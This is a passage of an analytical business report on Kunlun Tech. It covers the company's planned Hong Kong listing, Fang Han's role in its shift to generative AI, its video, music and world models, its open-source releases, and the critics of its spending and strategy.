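The Xianlai sale may help Kunlun's next results, as the chip company did. In its accounts at the end of September, Kunlun valued the assets it was about to sell at roughly 360 million yuan after debts, about half the agreed price.

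### The plan to list in Hong Kong

On 10 August 2026 the board voted seven to none to issue H shares, which are mainland companies' shares that trade in Hong Kong. The new shares may make up at most 10% of the enlarged total. Kunlun had 1.285 billion shares, so the limit is about 143 million new ones. The banks running the sale may sell up to 15% more if demand is strong.

Kunlun has not set a price. At the Shenzhen closing price of 33.25 yuan on 30 October, 143 million shares would be worth about 4.7 billion yuan, less than Kunlun spent on selling in nine months. The shares fell 12.5% that day, after the third-quarter results, to about half their January peak. Hong Kong investors often pay less than the mainland price, so the plan could well raise less than that.

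Kunlun Tech lists AI research first among the uses of the money from the share issue, followed by running and selling AI products, then promotion and winning users worldwide. The list also includes acquisitions and working capital. It gives no amounts, so the board could spend much of the money on marketing. The issue would reduce the combined stake of Zhou and the Yingrui partnership from 26.1% to about 23.5%, which would probably still be enough to control the company.

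Shareholders approved the listing plan on 26 August. Kunlun also needs clearance from the mainland securities regulator, the Hong Kong exchange and Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission. On 30 October, 雷 mentioned no later step, so the listing was probably still being prepared.

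## Fang's own statements: the turn to AI and its critics

Accounts differ on when Kunlun turned to AI. In the July 2026 profile, 赵 writes that the board decided in November 2023, at Fang's strong urging, to drop the company's new-energy business and bet fully on AIGC (AI-generated content, the Chinese business term for generative AI). The ITBear report on 昆仑万维 dates the strategy of going "all in" on AIGC and AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work that people do) to 2022. Company announcements from the time show that Kunlun was building AI models by 2022 and left new energy in late 2023.

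### From AI music to a chatbot

Kunlun Tech (2023) dates its first AI work to 2020, in music. It opened a research group, the MusicX Lab, in January 2022 and expanded into text, images and programming the same year in partnership with another company, Singularity AI. Fang announced the resulting models and their open-source release at a conference in Beijing in December 2022, according to Open Source For You's *The Whole Set Of AIGC Algorithms And Models Are Now Available* (2022). The models included a Chinese language model of the GPT-3 type, a chatbot built on it and a music model, SkyMusic.

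OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about two weeks earlier, so Kunlun must have started before the rush that followed. The timeline in Kunlun Tech's *About Us* labels 2022 "ALL in AIGC" and mentions AGI as part of the strategy only from 2023. But "all in" was an exaggeration, because by the end of 2022 Kunlun had also put 300 million yuan into a battery company, Beijing Green Vanadium, according to the metals-market service SMM (2023).

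Kunlun began invitation-only testing of its chatbot, Skywork (天工), on 17 April 2023. Its English announcement describes the model as both "200-billion-level" and "100-billion-scale", so the size is uncertain. In June it announced a plan to spend $560 million buying Singularity AI and putting new capital into it (Yicai Global, *Kunlun Tech to Spend USD560 Million to Acquire, Increase Capital of LLM*, 2023). That was about 4 billion yuan, or four-fifths of Kunlun's revenue for the year. Singularity AI had earned only 4.2 million yuan in 2022, so Kunlun was paying for researchers and technology.

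In its August 2023 half-year report, Kunlun Tech warned investors that its growing spending on AI could lead to losses. Jin Tian was still chairman and Kunlun still owned the battery company, so Kunlun's commitment to AI came before both Fang's chairmanship and the exit from new energy.

### The sale to Zhou

Beijing Green Vanadium sells flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of vanadium solution. In late August 2023 it agreed to supply a one-megawatt system, according to Zhitong Finance's *Kunlun Wanwei (300418.SZ) subsidiary and Yida Innovation signed a vanadium battery equipment* (2023). Kunlun's board elected Fang chairman on 11 September. Two days later it approved a letter of intent to sell Green Vanadium, and on 21 November it approved the sale (昆仑万维). Zhao gives the date of the second vote, about ten weeks after the board agreed to the sale in principle.

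The buyer was Zhou Yahui, Kunlun's controlling shareholder. SMM put the expected price at 400 to 450 million yuan for half of the company's shares, plus bonds convertible into another 10%. Fang may well have pressed for the sale, and the timing fits, since it came two days after his election. But Zhou, as the buyer, is very unlikely to have opposed it, and Zhao cites no director or document for the "strong urging". The board's list for 2023 shows which motions passed but not who argued for them, so it can't establish whether Fang pressed for the sale. None of those motions was a commitment to AIGC, though a company can change strategy without a formal vote.

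A purchase that Kunlun announced on 20 September offers better evidence of Fang's personal involvement. Kunlun agreed to pay 680 million yuan for 58% of the chip company Aijie Kexin, to secure a stable supply of computing power, according to Xu (2023), in *China’s Kunlun Tech to Buy 58% Stake in AI Startup Aijie Kexin*. The board met seventeen times that year but never voted on this deal. In April, however, it had authorised the chairman to handle outside transactions. Fang had been chairman for nine days, so he probably approved the purchase under that authority.

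### How Fang shares the credit

Fang claims less credit for the turn to AI than Zhao gives him. By his own account, which Zhao also reports, he and Zhou discussed the company's direction together and settled on AI. This is more believable because people seldom invent stories that reduce their own credit, but Fang also has a reason to be generous to Zhou, whose votes could remove him. Fang's account is good evidence of what he wanted others to believe at the time, but it can't establish who first proposed AI or whether either man needed persuading.

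Later events support the shared version. In March 2026 Zhou presented Kunlun's AI strategy at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The report on 昆仑万维 gives his title as chairman and chief executive of Skywork AI, the group's AI business. Zhou had rejoined Kunlun's board two months earlier, but the Skywork post was an executive one, which suggests that the founder was directing much of the AI work himself. The chief scientist, Cheng Yu, explained the models, and Fang spoke about their economic value, predicting that a billion creators might one day use AI to make content for seven billion people.

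### The models in 2026

The forum report calls the new strategy "3+1", meaning three content platforms and one AI agent built on four models. 昆仑万维 (2026) calls it "4+3" in its annual report summary. The four models make video (SkyReels), music (Mureka), interactive worlds (Matrix-Game), and text and multimodal output (Skywork).

In March, SkyReels V4 ranked first in two categories of the Artificial Analysis video arena, text to video with sound and image to video with sound. Voters compare pairs of clips without knowing which model made them, so the ranking is stronger evidence than Kunlun's own tests, but new models can change such rankings within weeks.

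Kunlun released two versions of its music model Mureka in July. One, O3, uses extra computation to review a song while composing it and correct passages that depart from the user's request. Fang described Mureka as one of the world's top two music models, according to AI云科技汇's *昆仑万维WAIC专场论坛* (2026). In an earlier interview he had ranked it first, as quoted in 赵's *昆仑万维两年巨亏31亿 董事长方汉却说“大厂” 走错了路 这是说谁？* (2026).

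Matrix-Game 3.5, also from July, is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change when someone acts in it. When a player presses a key to turn left, for example, the model generates the view to the left. The hard part is remembering earlier views, so that a player who turns back sees the same house in the same place. Matrix-Game cuts earlier frames into small patches and estimates where each patch lies in three-dimensional space. It then finds the patches that should be visible from the current position, redraws them from that angle and uses the result to guide the next frame. The model has 5 billion parameters, produces 20 frames a second at 720p on one processor, and has a memory of one minute.

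### What Kunlun releases openly

Kunlun says it open-sourced more than ten models in 2025, including the Skywork-R1V series and the Matrix world model, but its timeline doesn't give the licence terms, which determine whether other developers may sell what they build with the models. "Open" releases also differ in what they include. Developers who get only the code for a model's architecture have to train their own version, which may be expensive, while those who also get the trained weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run it immediately. For Matrix-Game 3.5, Kunlun promised only an open "core architecture", which may not include everything needed to run the model.

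Outside researchers have built on earlier versions of Matrix-Game. A team led by Saining Xie at New York University used version 2.0 to build Solaris, a multiplayer world model, and researchers at NVIDIA and Zhejiang University built on version 3.0. The credit for Matrix-Game belongs to Cheng's team, and there is no similar evidence that other people came to depend on Fang's work on Chinese Linux.

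Fang's Linux years could explain the open models, but commercial reasons could explain them equally well. Open releases bring a smaller company attention and free testing, and help it recruit researchers who want to publish. Zhao mentions Fang's part in the open-source movement but doesn't quote him linking it to the models, and Fang doesn't make the link in his reported remarks in July either.

### Fang's business reasoning

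Fang thinks competition among AI platform companies will be harsher than in earlier periods of the internet. He argues that spending alone can't preserve a technical lead because users aren't yet very loyal. If they leave as soon as a rival has a better model, a company has to keep spending to stay ahead, so a smaller company needs income to keep competing. "How much you earn isn't important," Fang said, "but being able to earn is." Zhao quotes these remarks without saying when or where Fang made them.

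Fang's argument is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Kunlun's heavy spending on marketing its short dramas. That spending pays off only if viewers stay, so much of it is lost if users are as disloyal as he says. He could answer that people are more attached to a drama app than to an AI model.

Fang agreed in the same interview that Kunlun would have to choose between chips, models and applications. He said it would concentrate first on areas where its models were strong and supported its existing businesses. Music and video fit this description because Kunlun can use both in its dramas.

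Fang's remark that large companies had taken the wrong path was about their choice of general-purpose AI agents, programs meant to handle any kind of multi-step task. He called such agents a "false proposition" (伪命题). He also said that AI was weakening the value of the large companies' platforms. He may have meant that a smaller company does better with agents for particular jobs, but Zhao doesn't give Fang's argument.

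The criticism looks odd given Kunlun's own product. In its timeline, the company says Skywork Super Agents ranked first on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. At the March forum, it presented the product as a general operating system for content creators. The focus on creators narrows the market, but their work includes writing, research, pictures and video, so the agent still has to be fairly general.

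### The July 2026 speech on world models

On 19 July 2026, at Kunlun's forum during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Fang called 2026 "year one of world models". He said the industry had concentrated for the past two years on generating text, images, video and music, and that from 2026 it would turn to understanding and interacting with the physical world.

Fang predicted that robots would use world models to rehearse an action before taking it, so companies would compete on how well their models handle unfamiliar places. He also predicted that world models would become basic infrastructure for video games within three to five years, replacing much of the work that teams of hundreds now do by hand. He expected AI music and video tools to spread from technical trials to the general public.

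The prediction about games is the easiest to check, and Matrix-Game 3.5 is still far from fulfilling it. An open-world game can last dozens of hours and has to keep track of what the player did in the first hour, while the model's memory covers a minute. Most games also run at 30 or 60 frames a second, and a studio would have to pay for a processor for each player. A hybrid is more plausible in the near term, with ordinary software storing the rules and the map while a model generates the scenery.

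Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, was more cautious at the same forum. He spoke about world models for making decisions, which predict the results of a series of actions. Small errors feed into later steps, so the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. His team has found a way to make it grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Another of their methods cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of the square root of the number of steps, so a 100-step plan needs a tenth as many. Even so, he described this as a direction still being explored, according to 韦 (2026), in *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？*.

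Wei also found that companies at the conference tended to define "world model" to fit whatever they were already building. Zhang Lihua, who co-created the PhysX physics engine, told her that today's models mostly learn from images and have trouble capturing physical laws accurately. The robotics founder Xu Huazhe warned that a robot trained inside a generated world may learn the model's quirks instead of how real objects behave. These concerns apply directly to Fang's first prediction, because Matrix-Game learned from more than 1,200 game scenes, and game physics is often simplified.

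### The critics and the company's replies

Zhao mainly criticizes Kunlun for spreading its resources across too many products. The strategy covers video, music, social apps and games, but Zhao thinks only the short dramas have attracted much notice. The budget supports this concern. Even if Kunlun had split all of its 2025 research spending equally among the four kinds of model, each would have received about 420 million yuan, or roughly $60 million.

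Zhao also contrasts Fang's claims of world-leading models with two years of heavy losses. This is a weaker argument, because a company can build a very good model and still lose money on it. The two commentators Zhao quotes, Kang Rui and Liu Qing, ask a better question, which is how long Kunlun can afford the strategy. Both hold senior posts at the website that published the articles, so they aren't independent analysts.

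Kunlun defends its losses as an investment. In its report for 2024, the company said that higher research spending had hurt the year's results but laid a foundation for long-term competitiveness. It had warned of losses in its August 2023 report and again in April 2024, in the first annual report that Fang vouched for as head of the company. The warnings show that management knew the risk, but not that the spending will pay off.

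In the same 2024 warning, Kunlun Tech said that ethical or legal disputes over its AI could damage its reputation and lead to penalties or compensation. The statement is about business risks and is little evidence of Fang's own views on AI safety or regulation. The company had used almost the same words under Jin Tian.

Kunlun has also begun to narrow its business. It said the August 2026 sale of Xianlai, its card-game unit, would help it focus on AI. But Xianlai's yearly profit had fallen from $174 million in 2018 to $10 million in 2025, according to InvestGame's *Kunlun Wanwei is selling Xianlai Huyu for 111m* (2026), and Kunlun was selling the unit for about 80% less than it had paid. Kunlun would have had good reason to sell even without an AI strategy.
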